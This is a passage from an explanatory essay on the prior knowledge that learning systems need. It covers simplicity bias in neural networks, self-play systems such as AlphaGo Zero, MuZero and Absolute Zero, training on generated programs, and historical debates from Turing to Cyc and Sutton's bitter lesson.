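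A small change would upset this balance. If each extra bit divided a function's probability by 1.74 instead of 2, all the functions of 110 bits together would be about a million times as likely as all the functions of 10 bits.

Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider range, which makes a network's output change more abruptly from one input to the next. They trained networks with the strong and the weak bias on 64 of the 128 combinations until each fitted them perfectly, then tested them on the other 64. The strongly biased networks made far fewer errors when the true function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. A learner that picked one of the 2⁶⁴ fitting functions at random did no better than chance, as expected from the counting argument.

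Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But there are so many complex functions that the network was still far more likely to compute a complex one.

The researchers then tried two larger image sets, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Widening the range of initial weights again led to more errors on new images. For the digits, they confirmed that the wider range also made random networks compute more complex functions. This evidence is less direct, because they could not calculate the probability of each function on problems of this size. They also expect that in large models such as GPT-4, the training method adds important biases.

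### Random weights are not random functions

Engineers normally train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. Many researchers thought this method caused networks to favour simple functions. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* by replacing gradient descent with "guess and check", which repeatedly draws all the weights at random until the network labels every training example correctly.

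A small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights had to tell two kinds of image apart after seeing between 2 and 32 examples. Some settings of its weights fit every training example but misclassify all 10,000 test images. Yet guess and check, which tries random weights until they fit the training examples, did about as well on new images as gradient descent.

The result has two limits. Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training loss, a measure that also reflects how confidently a network gives the right answers. When training loss was not matched, gradient descent did much better, because guessing mostly finds networks that barely fit the training data. Guessing also becomes impractical with larger training sets, so for those the researchers used other searches that avoid gradients. They acknowledge that those experiments do not directly test whether random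 weights are enough.

*Neural Redshift* (2024), by Teney and colleagues, traces the effect to the network's design. The effect persisted when they changed the measure of error, but disappeared when they replaced the network with an architecture built to have no preference for simple functions.

In the earlier example of a function on the numbers 0 to 18, a statistician picked fitting *functions* at random and learned nothing. Picking fitting *weights* at random works better because many settings of the weights compute the same function, and more settings compute a simple function than a complex one. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024).

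Suppose a network has 100 inputs, one layer of 1,000 hidden units and one output, and that five hidden units are enough to compute the true function. The network has 100,000 weights leading into the hidden units and 1,000 leading out of them, and each weight can take 256 values, including zero. A random network will compute the function if 1,500 of its 101,000 weights are right. These are the 500 weights leading into five particular hidden units and all 1,000 outgoing weights, which must be zero for the other 995 units. The remaining 99,500 weights can take any value, because the units they feed don't affect the output.

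Let p be the probability that a random network computes the true function. Buzaglo and colleagues proved that the first random network to fit all the examples will have an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples is larger than

(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

The formula resembles the one for mushrooms, with ln(1/p) in place of the logarithm of the number of rules. The reason is that the random guesses can be listed before seeing any data, and the true function typically appears within about the first 1/p of them. The true function always fits the data, so the search stops there or earlier. The method therefore chooses from only about 1/p rules, however many functions the network could compute.

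For an error below 10 percent with a probability of 95 percent, the formula gives these figures:

| Hidden units the true function needs | Weights that must be right | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,500 | 83,000 |
| 50 | 6,000 | 333,000 |
| 500 | 51,000 | 2.8 million |
| 1,000 | 101,000 | 5.6 million |

Every row uses the same learner. It needs far fewer examples when a small network could have produced the labels, but has no advantage when only the full network could have. This is the same relationship between a bias and its environment as in Premise 2.

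The theorem for deep networks assumes that each weight can take only a limited set of values and that every label is correct. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) removes both assumptions, showing that random networks that fit their data can generalise when weights vary continuously, and even when someone has falsified some of the labels. The network has to reproduce the false labels, but if there are few of them, its error elsewhere can stay small. Madhow and Wang call guess and check the "dumbest possible" learning rule because it does not favour simple networks, so the bias towards small networks comes entirely from the architecture.

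### Soft biases and shared structure

Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that these results need no new theory of learning, because networks have a soft inductive bias. A hard bias rules functions out, while a soft one keeps them available but favours some. A learner restricted to straight lines can never learn a cubic. One that allows every polynomial but penalizes each higher power will choose a line when a line fits, and can still learn a cubic when enough data require one.

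Mingard and colleagues compared the two kinds of bias by giving their learners a hard limit, which excluded every function above a chosen complexity. When the limit was below the complexity of the true function, the learners usually could not fit the training data. Raising the limit above that complexity made the unbiased learner steadily worse, because more wrong functions fitted the data. The performance of the strongly biased network hardly changed, since it rarely learned complex functions even when the limit allowed them. The size of the hypothesis class therefore matters much less when a learner has a soft preference for simple functions.

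The same reasoning applies to learners other than neural networks. In 2020 Wilson and Pavel Izmailov repeated the random-label experiments with Gaussian processes, an older statistical method that can fit almost any data but strongly favours smooth functions. This method could also fit random labels and still generalise from true ones.

A soft bias still has to suit the problem. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a learner with every function available will always find one that fits its data, but has no guarantee of doing well on new cases unless its preferences happen to be right. If the learner is limited to a small class of functions, its training error is a reliable guide to its error on new cases, but may be high. Learning theory can rule out a poor fit to the training data or a large gap between training error and error on new cases, but not both at once.

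*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why one neural network design suits so many subjects. The datasets people collect are highly compressible, unlike nearly all possible datasets, and the paper argues that neural networks are also biased toward low complexity.

To test this, Goldblum and colleagues trained networks designed for images on tables of data from unrelated fields. The networks could still compress the labels, meaning that describing the trained network and its mistakes took fewer bits than listing the labels. Random labels cannot be compressed in this way, so the networks must have found a pattern they were not designed to find. Language models also tended to generate sequences of low complexity, even before training, when their weights were still random. Goldblum and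 colleagues concluded that different subjects need not require different learners, although people often infer from the no-free-lunch theorems that they do.

### What the word "simplicity" leaves out

In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) accept that networks have some such bias but doubt that calling it simplicity explains why networks succeed. They use "benign interpolation" to name the puzzle that a network can fit its training data perfectly and still generalise.

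In classical learning theory, a class of functions is simple if it has a low VC dimension. Theorems link this kind of simplicity to a small gap between training error and error on new data, whatever the world is like. The new explanations instead call individual functions simple if they are smooth, have small weights or take few bits to describe. Sterkenburg and colleagues found no comparable theorem for these properties. They argue that calling such functions simple makes a substantial assumption about which functions are good look like a general rule of method.

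Measures of simplicity also conflict with one another, and the solution that is simpler by a given measure is not always more accurate. Zhang and colleagues described a method that recognises handwritten digits by choosing the smallest weights that fit the data. Processing the images with a standard filter beforehand halved the error, even though it made the solution less simple by this measure, raising the size of the weights from about 220 to 390.

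Encryption shows that the simplicity neural networks favour differs from Solomonoff's, which is based on program length. A good cipher with a fixed key is a short program, so its output has low Kolmogorov complexity however long it runs. But the output looks random to anyone without the key, and a network that learned to predict it would have broken the cipher. Networks favour only some of the functions with short descriptions, and whether these include the function a task requires depends on the subject.

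The theorem by Buzaglo and colleagues connects a kind of simplicity to good predictions, but it assumes that a small network could have produced the labels, which is an assumption about the world. Sterkenburg and colleagues find that guarantees based on compressing a trained network also rely on such an assumption. These guarantees can be informative for real networks, but only because real datasets have a great deal of structure, which has to be assumed separately.

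Sterkenburg and colleagues object that citing deep learning's success as evidence that the world is simple gets the explanation backwards, because simplicity was supposed to explain the success. The success may be evidence of simplicity, but the explanation needs other evidence that the world is simple.

Facts about particular kinds of data, rather than a general principle of simplicity, might explain why one kind of network succeeds on many tasks. People may help to make data simple through the way they collect and classify them. Or each subject may have its own regularities, as Batterman and Woodward argued in 2025 about photographs, whose statistics follow patterns that deep networks are well suited to exploit.

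The criticism weakens the explanation more than it weakens the evidence for a bias. Mingard and colleagues used a compression method to measure complexity independently of how well networks learned, and when they changed the bias, performance changed too. So the claim that networks succeed because they favour the right functions is more than a restatement of their success. But it doesn't explain why photographs, sentences and proteins should all be simple in the way that networks favour.

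### Good predictions from the wrong model

The fit between networks and the world is also incomplete. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict where a planet would go next. Kepler could also predict planetary motion, and Newton later explained it with a single law of gravity that also covers falling objects and tides. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had made a similar step from prediction to explanation.

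To find out, they trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the force acting on each planet. A learner whose bias reflected Newton's mechanics should need few examples, since force depends only on the masses and the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched these predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity that changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network seemed to have learned rules of thumb that worked for its original task but not for the new one.

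The network could predict the next position without Newton's law. Whatever it learned instead was evidently easier to reach from its starting point, even though Newton's law is very simple by a physicist's standards and a general preference for simplicity should have favoured it. A physics student approaches the force problem with a different bias, having learned about mass and force from many other situations. In Baxter's terms, predicting orbits was only one task, and one task does not determine which features will be useful in others.

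*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes reversing the usual preference for simple rules on problems that took evolution millions of years to solve, because these are unlikely to have trivial solutions. If a very simple rule appears to solve one, it probably relies on a superficial feature of the training data, such as the grass behind cows in photographs. Such a rule can pass a test on similar photographs and fail on a cow standing on a beach.

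Tables of data are another weakness. Teney and colleagues, cited by Sterkenburg and colleagues, found that the usual preference for simple functions suits image classification but is inadequate for learning from tables. TabPFN does well on tables because training on invented ones gave it a more suitable bias.

### Whether the objection succeeds

The success of one design on many subjects is compatible with premise 1, that data alone settle no prediction, and the experiments support that premise. Chiang and colleagues' network could have fit every training example and still been wrong about every test image, so its good performance depended on which fitting function it learned.

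The objection does not refute premise 2 either. When Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias, networks generalised worse, and a learner with no bias did no better than chance. Even guess and check, which has no clever training method, depended on the bias in the architecture. A design made without any knowledge of proteins still favours some patterns over others in any data it is trained on, so the objection was wrong to assume that it has no bias about proteins.

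The objection does refute a stronger claim, that every subject needs its own specially designed learner. "Environment" in premise 2 can mean as broad a range as the kinds of data that people collect, and a single soft bias can fit much of that range. Experiments have to determine how well it fits each part. Engineers also tend to apply networks where they expect to find a pattern and drop projects where they find none, so a list of successes makes the bias look more general than it is.

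## What systems said to learn from scratch start with

Networks that learn from photographs or text depend on what people chose to photograph and write. Some researchers have tried to do without human data, and have given their systems names such as AlphaGo Zero and Absolute Zero. But the designers supplied something in every case, from the rules of a game to a fully trained language model. These systems therefore do not refute the claim that learning requires prior knowledge, as a system that learned well from nothing would.

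### AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. DeepMind's program AlphaGo trained on the games of human experts, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, then introduced AlphaGo Zero, which trained without the human games.

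AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network, which starts with random weights. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The program chooses each move by running a tree search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play a little further than before, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that the search has seldom tried, and the network then evaluates the position it reaches. The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone. The program plays both sides of each game. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates of the winner closer to the actual result, which improves later searches.

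At the start, the network's estimates are worthless, so the only real information comes from the rules, which determine who won each finished game. Every game of Go has a winner, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game partly because its designers had chosen a problem that always gives feedback, whereas someone guessing at the lock with twenty steps almost never gets a reward.

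AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days of training. After 36 hours, it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. Prior knowledge from the human games made this network stronger at first, and it remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program beat it within 24 hours of training.

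The program's design contributed a great deal to its playing strength. When the researchers trained different networks on the same games, switching to a newer kind of convolutional network added more than 600 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Using one network for both choosing moves and predicting winners, instead of two separate ones, added about 600 more. Together the changes added about 1,200 points, and a player that far behind would expect to win about one game in 1,000.

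The search mattered even more. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, was rated 5,185. When it skipped the search and played the move its network gave the highest probability, it was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaGo Zero's designers also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board does not change who is winning, by training the network on all eight versions of each position. Chess and shogi (Japanese chess) lack these symmetries because pawns move only forwards. Silver, Hubert and colleagues therefore left this knowledge out of their next program, AlphaZero, even when it played Go (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

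DeepMind also stopped tuning the search for each game. AlphaZero used the same design and settings for chess, shogi and Go, except that the random noise that makes it explore was scaled to each game's typical number of legal moves. Each game still needed its own network, trained from random weights.

In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a champion chess program, with 28 wins and 72 draws, and Elmo, the champion shogi program, with 90 wins, two draws and eight losses. It also beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40, although it had less built-in knowledge of Go. Extra computation may have made up for some of the missing knowledge, because in each of its 700,000 training steps AlphaZero used twice as many positions as AlphaGo Zero did per step.

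The chess result is more surprising, because the assumptions built into a convolutional network suit chess less well than Go. In chess, a pawn's options depend on its row, and a queen can cross the board in one move. AlphaZero still overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games.

AlphaZero still used the rules in its search to work out the position each imagined move would lead to. Its successor, MuZero, learned to predict the consequences of moves. As *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains, MuZero's network converts the board or the screen into a set of internal numbers, then updates these numbers for each imagined move. The numbers do not have to describe the real board, as long as they lead to good plans. MuZero kept AlphaZero's search, matched its superhuman play in the three board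 games, and achieved the best results of its time on Atari video games.

The rules were still part of MuZero's training, because it played its games in software that applied them and declared the winner. Its designers removed the rules only from its planning, so it had to learn from play what its moves would do.

### Marcus's criticism

The papers on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both used the phrase *tabula rasa* (blank slate). In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) objected that neither program was one. Marcus treats any mind as the product of experience, built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world and built-in knowledge. A blank slate would have only experience and a very simple learning rule. DeepMind's programmers had given AlphaGo Zero a tree search, a convolutional network, the rules of Go, the layout of the board and a way to exploit its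 symmetries.

Marcus noted that an earlier DeepMind program, which learned Atari games in 2015, was closer to a blank slate than AlphaGo Zero. It received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, and it had no tree search. Marcus suspected that it would have failed at Go, and inferred that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its success to its additional structure. He had no experiment to show this, but AlphaGo Zero was more than 2,000 Elo points weaker without its search, which supports his inference.

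The best argument that AlphaZero learned from scratch is that its built-in knowledge was limited and general. Stockfish relied on hand-written features such as king safety and pawn structure, which experts had refined for decades. AlphaZero replaced them with the rules and a method that worked for three games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that game-specific programming had worked well until then, and that AlphaZero was the first program to be both general and strong.

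MuZero strengthens this reply. Marcus had predicted that a system able to play both board games and video games would probably need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's programs. MuZero did need a new component, its learned model, but it played both kinds of game with less built-in knowledge of each. Marcus's point about flexibility was more convincing. A person who knows Go can play on a larger board or try to lose on purpose, whereas these programs would probably have needed retraining to do either.

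The rules of a board game are also a very unusual kind of prior knowledge, because they are complete. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* that brute-force search could in principle solve Go. With unlimited computing power, the rules would be enough to work out the value of every position, so AlphaZero's training was more like a very long calculation than like learning about an unknown world. AlphaZero is therefore not a counterexample to Premise 1, which is that data alone do not determine any prediction.

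Marcus also objects to calling evolution a form of learning, since the word could then cover any change over time, even the formation of rocks. The reworded premise 3 does count natural selection as learning. But selection differs from rock formation because organisms, unlike rocks, leave copies of themselves in proportion to how well they suit their surroundings. That is why the formula for selection has the same form as Bayes' rule. In any case, Marcus agrees that evolution builds prior knowledge into animals, which is what the premise requires.

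### A pretrained model that sets its own exercises

Language models have also learned by playing against themselves. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model that invents programming exercises and then tries to solve them. The model writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to find the correct output. The model then has to work out the output from the program and the input, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples of its inputs and outputs.

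The model gets a reward for correct answers and for setting exercises of the right difficulty. It gets no reward for setting an exercise that it always or never solves. For any other exercise, the reward is the share of attempts that fail, which is 0.75 if the model solves the exercise one time in four.

In the exercises that ask for a program, infinitely many programs fit the examples, so the examples alone do not determine the answer. The designers addressed this practical engineering case of premise 1 by having the model add a description of the program in words.

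Zhao and colleagues applied the method to a seven-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Coder, which its developers had already trained on large amounts of text and code. "Zero data" therefore means that nobody supplied exercises during this last stage of training, apart from one example program that returns its input unchanged. The model's average score on tests of coding and mathematics rose from 40.2 to 50.4 percent, compared with 48.6 percent for the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems collected by people.

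The starting weights made a large difference. The same method raised the average score of another pretrained model, Llama 3.1, only from 16.0 to 19.2 percent. The coding version of Qwen began 3.6 points behind the general version in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead, so its earlier training on code helped it learn more from exercises written in code.

### Learning from programs instead of people

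Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) started from random weights and generated all the training data by computer. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, they generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for at most 1,000 steps and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. The random programs act as a prior, much as TabPFN's invented tables do. With unlimited data and a perfect learner, the network's predictions would approach those of a version of Solomonoff induction restricted to programs of limited length and running time.

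*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that in practice networks generally only approximate the ideal predictor, even with plenty of data, because their size is limited and their training is imperfect. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that larger networks predicted the programs' output better. The team's transformers were only slightly more accurate than random guessing on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The team observes that books and conversations are about things that matter to people, whereas the output of random programs need not be.

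Cowsik and colleagues tried to improve on random programs by training a second network, the generator, to write the programs. A computer runs them, and the learner tries to predict the bytes they produce. Both networks start with random weights. The difficulty is deciding which programs the generator should write. Rewarding it for output that is hard to predict does not work, because random bytes are as hard to predict as anything can be and teach the learner nothing.

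The researchers chose a different reward after trying several at small scale. They compare how a program's output would change the learner's weights with how those weights have changed over the second half of training so far. If the two changes point in similar directions, the generator gets a high reward. Output that the learner has already mastered would barely change the weights, and random output would push them in unrelated directions, so both get a low reward.

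Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on web text, photographs, speech, music, DNA and computer code, without training it on any of them. They measured log loss in bits per byte. A learner that considers all 256 possible bytes equally likely scores 8, and lower is better. These are results for small learners with about a million weights:

| Data | Trained on the generator's programs | Trained on random programs |
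|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 |
| C computer code | 4.16 | 7.92 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 |
| Photographs | 5.96 | 7.83 |
| DNA | 2.29 | 3.02 |

The generator clearly helped, and larger networks with more training improved steadily. But 5.34 bits is still a poor score for English, since knowing only how often each character occurs would reduce the loss to about 4.5 bits. More impressively, the learner could reverse a string or add two numbers after seeing enough examples in its input, although nobody had trained it on these tasks.

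The generator also found programs that write the Fibonacci numbers within 512 rounds. Among 164 million programs drawn at random, none did so.

The researchers supplied more than "zero" would mean if taken literally. They added ten shortcuts to the programming language for common operations, such as clearing a memory cell, because these seemed to speed up learning. They also chose the size of the learning steps and other settings by testing which worked best on web text and DNA. They acknowledge that this lets in a little information about natural data.

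They also compared the learner with one trained on text from randomly generated grammars. The grammar text gave better results on text and code, while the generator's programs gave better results on images, music and speech. One would expect this split if each source of data provides a bias that suits some environments better than others.

Cowsik and colleagues distinguish patterns that many kinds of data share, such as repetition, from facts about a particular world. Computation can supply the shared patterns, but a learner needs contact with the world to learn facts such as that "chien" is French for "dog". Knowing the shared patterns does let it learn such facts from less data. When the researchers then trained on recorded sounds, a network that had first learned from generated programs finished after 320 million bytes, while one that started from random weights needed 496 million.

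### Why generated data are not the whole explanation

Ebtekar and colleagues discuss both experiments and argue that generated data alone cannot explain success on new inputs. The counting argument also applies to data from random programs. If a trained network does well on new sequences, its architecture or training method must have favoured the right functions before it saw any data.

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 256 symbols from a kind of random source whose best possible predictor is known. A large transformer matched that predictor, and a large LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time, came close. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did much better. The training data were the same, so the difference came from the architecture.

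The data matter too. Cowsik and colleagues used the same architecture with three sources of data and got very different results. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore recommend studying how far networks favour short programs before any training, which would show how much the design contributes.

The table lists what the designers of each system provided:

| System | Rules or simulator | Source of feedback | Design | Starting weights | Problem |
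|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules of Go, also used in planning | Win or loss | Convolutional network and tree search | Random | Go |
| AlphaZero | Rules of each game, also used in planning | Win, draw or loss | Convolutional network and tree search | Random | Chess, shogi and Go |
| MuZero | Game software, not used in planning | Result or score | Learned model and tree search | Random | Board games and Atari |
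| Absolute Zero | Software that runs Python | Correct answers and suitable difficulty | Transformer | Pretrained on human text and code | Programming exercises |
| Grau-Moya and colleagues | Software that runs random programs | Prediction error | Transformers, LSTMs and others | Random | Predicting programs' output |
| Cowsik and colleagues | Software that runs programs, with ten shortcuts | Prediction error, and the learner's progress | Two transformers | Random | Writing programs and predicting their output |

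### A bet on experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, wants to extend this approach far beyond games. In the 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", he and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued that AI systems should learn mainly from their own experience, because what they can learn from human data is limited. Silver then left DeepMind and started a company in London, Ineffable Intelligence. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*). Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, has also invested and gives the company access to the country's largest AI supercomputers.

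In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of the company's investors, Huang and Lin, describe its goal as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining, no human data and no people to imitate. This amounts to learning from scratch in three senses: random starting weights, no human examples and no earlier tasks. The claim does not rule out built-in structure or assumptions. Huang and Lin also write that the agent will learn in "a world built to teach it", and whoever builds that world will have to decide what it contains and what earns a reward.

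They cite AlphaGo Zero as evidence, saying that removing human training data raised the program's Elo rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. But AlphaGo Zero also had a better network than its predecessor, and the comparison of network designs showed that this accounted for about 1,200 points. A fairer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which had the same algorithm and architecture but used human games and hand-written features. Master's rating was 4,858, against 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, so the gain from doing without human knowledge was about 300 points rather than 1,300.

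Go also had a perfect simulator, but no such simulator exists for the wider goal. Huang and Lin imagine a machine that works out the laws of physics from first principles. In a simulated world, an agent could discover only the laws that the programmers had written into it. To check whether those laws hold in the real world, it would have to make measurements there, where experiments are slow and some mistakes are permanent. Similarly, agents that talk only to each other might invent a language, but they could not learn English without meeting people or reading what people have written.

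## How much prior knowledge to build into an AI system

Every learner described so far got some of its knowledge from its designers, even if that was only the rules of a game. Designers can choose how much to supply and in what form. They can write facts and rules into a program by hand, which takes people's time. They can build structure into the learner, as they do in a convolutional network, but that structure may turn out to be wrong. Or they can train the system on other data beforehand and let that training supply the bias, which takes a great deal of data and computing power. AI researchers have disagreed about the best mixture since 1950.

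### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) estimated how long it would take to program an adult mind by hand. He guessed that a machine would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate about sixty people could finish the job in fifty years if they discarded none of their work.

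To save time, Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook because he hoped it contained so little mechanism that it would be easy to program. He did not expect the first attempt to get the child right, so experimenters would teach one machine, see how well it learned and then try another, much as evolution tries out mutations. They could work faster than evolution because a person who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a way to fix it. The child's starting knowledge would come from earlier trials, as we would expect from premise 3.

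Turing also pointed out that if a teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. He imagined a child who has to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing the words and gets a blow for every wrong guess. He therefore proposed a separate channel for instructions, such as a symbolic language.

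Turing left open how much the child machine should contain. He suggested either making it as simple as possible or building in a complete system of logic with a store of facts and definitions, and researchers later tried both.

### McCarthy's well-designed child

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, asked in a 1979 draft paper, *Locke*, whether a program "without innate ideas" could learn what people know from observation and reflection, as the philosopher John Locke thought people do. He doubted it, but called the question roughly semi-decidable, because one successful program would settle it, while no number of failures would show that it can't be done.

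In *The Well-Designed Child*, McCarthy (1997) argued that what a child learns depends on the structure its mind has at birth. Objects continue to exist when nobody is looking at them and usually move continuously, so evolution has probably prepared children to see the world that way. In passages quoted by Sparks (2001), McCarthy added that the main features of the world have existed for billions of years, and that no person or animal should have to learn them afresh. He thought attempts to build an artificial baby had always failed because their designers imagined a baby that takes nothing for granted except its sensations.

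McCarthy wanted a robot child to start with ideas such as three-dimensional objects, continuous motion, and kinds of things whose members share undiscovered properties. He also thought it needed focused curiosity, because a baby equally curious about everything would waste its time on useless details. For example, the saw marks on his office wall contained as much information, in the mathematical sense, as the facts about what was available for lunch.

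McCarthy (2007) described in a set of slides an experiment by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke with two-month-old babies. The babies watched an object go behind a screen and another come out on the far side, timed as if the first had knocked the second along. Once the babies were bored, the experimenters took the screen away. Some babies then saw the first object hit the second, and others saw it stop short while the second moved off anyway. Babies look longer at things that surprise them, and these babies looked longer when the objects did not touch. Babies who had not watched the first part looked at both versions for the same time. McCarthy concluded that babies have inborn expectations about how things move, although these babies had already had two months to learn. He challenged AI researchers to build a robot baby that could pass the test honestly, meaning that it could start out knowing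 about collisions and hidden objects but would have to combine the two itself.

Garrido and colleagues took up a similar challenge in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025). They trained a network to fill in hidden parts of ordinary videos and then showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. They used the network's prediction error as the equivalent of the babies' surprise. On one standard test, the error was larger for the impossible clip in 98 percent of pairs. Even a network trained on one week of video did better than chance. These networks had no built-in concept of an object, which weakens McCarthy's case for building one in.

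The designers' choice of what the network should predict still mattered. Their network predicted a compact summary of the hidden part of the video, and it learned to produce that summary during the same training. Networks that predicted the individual pixels scored closer to chance. This agrees with Spelke (2009), who wrote that any learning mechanism needs unlearned abilities to analyse its input and draw inferences from it. The experiment suggests that those abilities can be quite general.

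### Cyc and the cost of writing knowledge by hand

Other researchers set out to write the knowledge down. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, argued that programs perform complex tasks well mainly because they know a lot about the subject. Their best example was Dendral, a program from the 1960s that worked out the structure of a molecule from measurements. For a molecule with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom, each added source of knowledge cut the number of structures the program had to consider:

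| Knowledge added | Candidate structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for one kind of measurement, from a mass spectrograph | 1,284,792 |
| Basic chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading a second kind, nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 |

Expert systems failed badly outside their subject. Lenat and Feigenbaum joked that a program for diagnosing skin diseases might decide that a rusty car had measles. They thought such programs lacked common sense, such as the knowledge that water flows downhill and that people live for one continuous stretch of time. Readers also use common sense to work out that "pen" means an enclosure in "the box is in the pen" and a writing tool in "the ink is in the pen".

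Lenat and Feigenbaum did not think a program that started with little knowledge could learn enough by itself. Two of Lenat's earlier programs had made discoveries and then stalled. One of them, AM, had begun with about 100 mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb. Lenat and Feigenbaum blamed the small starting stock and called the problem a Catch-22, because a program that knows little learns slowly and so continues to know little. They observed that newborn brains avoid this problem because evolution has already fitted them for learning useful facts. They proposed that people write a large store of common sense for machines by hand. Once the store was big enough, the program could learn faster by reading than by having people type in knowledge.

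The developers of Cyc, a project begun in 1984, estimated that its store of knowledge would need under a million entries, about the number a person accumulates by adulthood at four lasting memories an hour. Writing them would take one person two centuries, or a team a decade, and cost $50 million. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) reported half a million entries and expected a hundred times as many by the end of 1994, at about which point Cyc would start to learn mostly on its own. His tongue-in-cheek answer to the question in his title was September 1, 1994.

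In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* described Cyc as only then ready for use. One of its rules was "you can't be in two places at the same time", according to PlanetKR's obituary *Douglas B. Lenat*. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) estimates that Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions, cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years, ten times the labour Lenat and Feigenbaum had planned for. The expected take-off in learning never came.

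Cyc's failure does not refute the Catch-22. Language models also learn new tasks quickly because they already know a great deal. But Lenat and Feigenbaum were wrong to predict that learning could not supply the first large store of knowledge, which language models got by predicting text during pretraining. They mocked colleagues who thought "If only our neural net were big enough", and a big enough network trained on enough text did acquire much of the common sense that Cyc's staff had been typing in.

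### Sutton's bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from seventy years of such projects that building researchers' knowledge of a subject into a system helps at first, but that the system later stops improving and a rival with less human knowledge and much more computation overtakes it. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Computer Go followed the same course twenty years later. In speech recognition, programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods in the 1970s, and deep learning later replaced those methods.

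Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. If a researcher had a fixed amount of it, building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But over slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and only some methods can use it. He names search and learning as the two that seem to keep improving without limit as computation grows.

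The mushroom problem shows how built-in knowledge can help a learner with few examples but limit it with many. Suppose the true rule is almost a conjunction, but even the best conjunction misclassifies 3 percent of mushrooms. A learner restricted to conjunctions will do well with few examples, but its error can never fall below 3 percent. A learner that allows every rule, and so can only memorise labels, is nearly useless with the same few examples. If all 1,048,576 descriptions are equally common, its error falls to 3 percent after about three million examples and then continues to fall. Whether to restrict the learner therefore depends on how many examples the designer can get. A soft bias, which favours conjunctions without excluding other rules, eases this trade-off.

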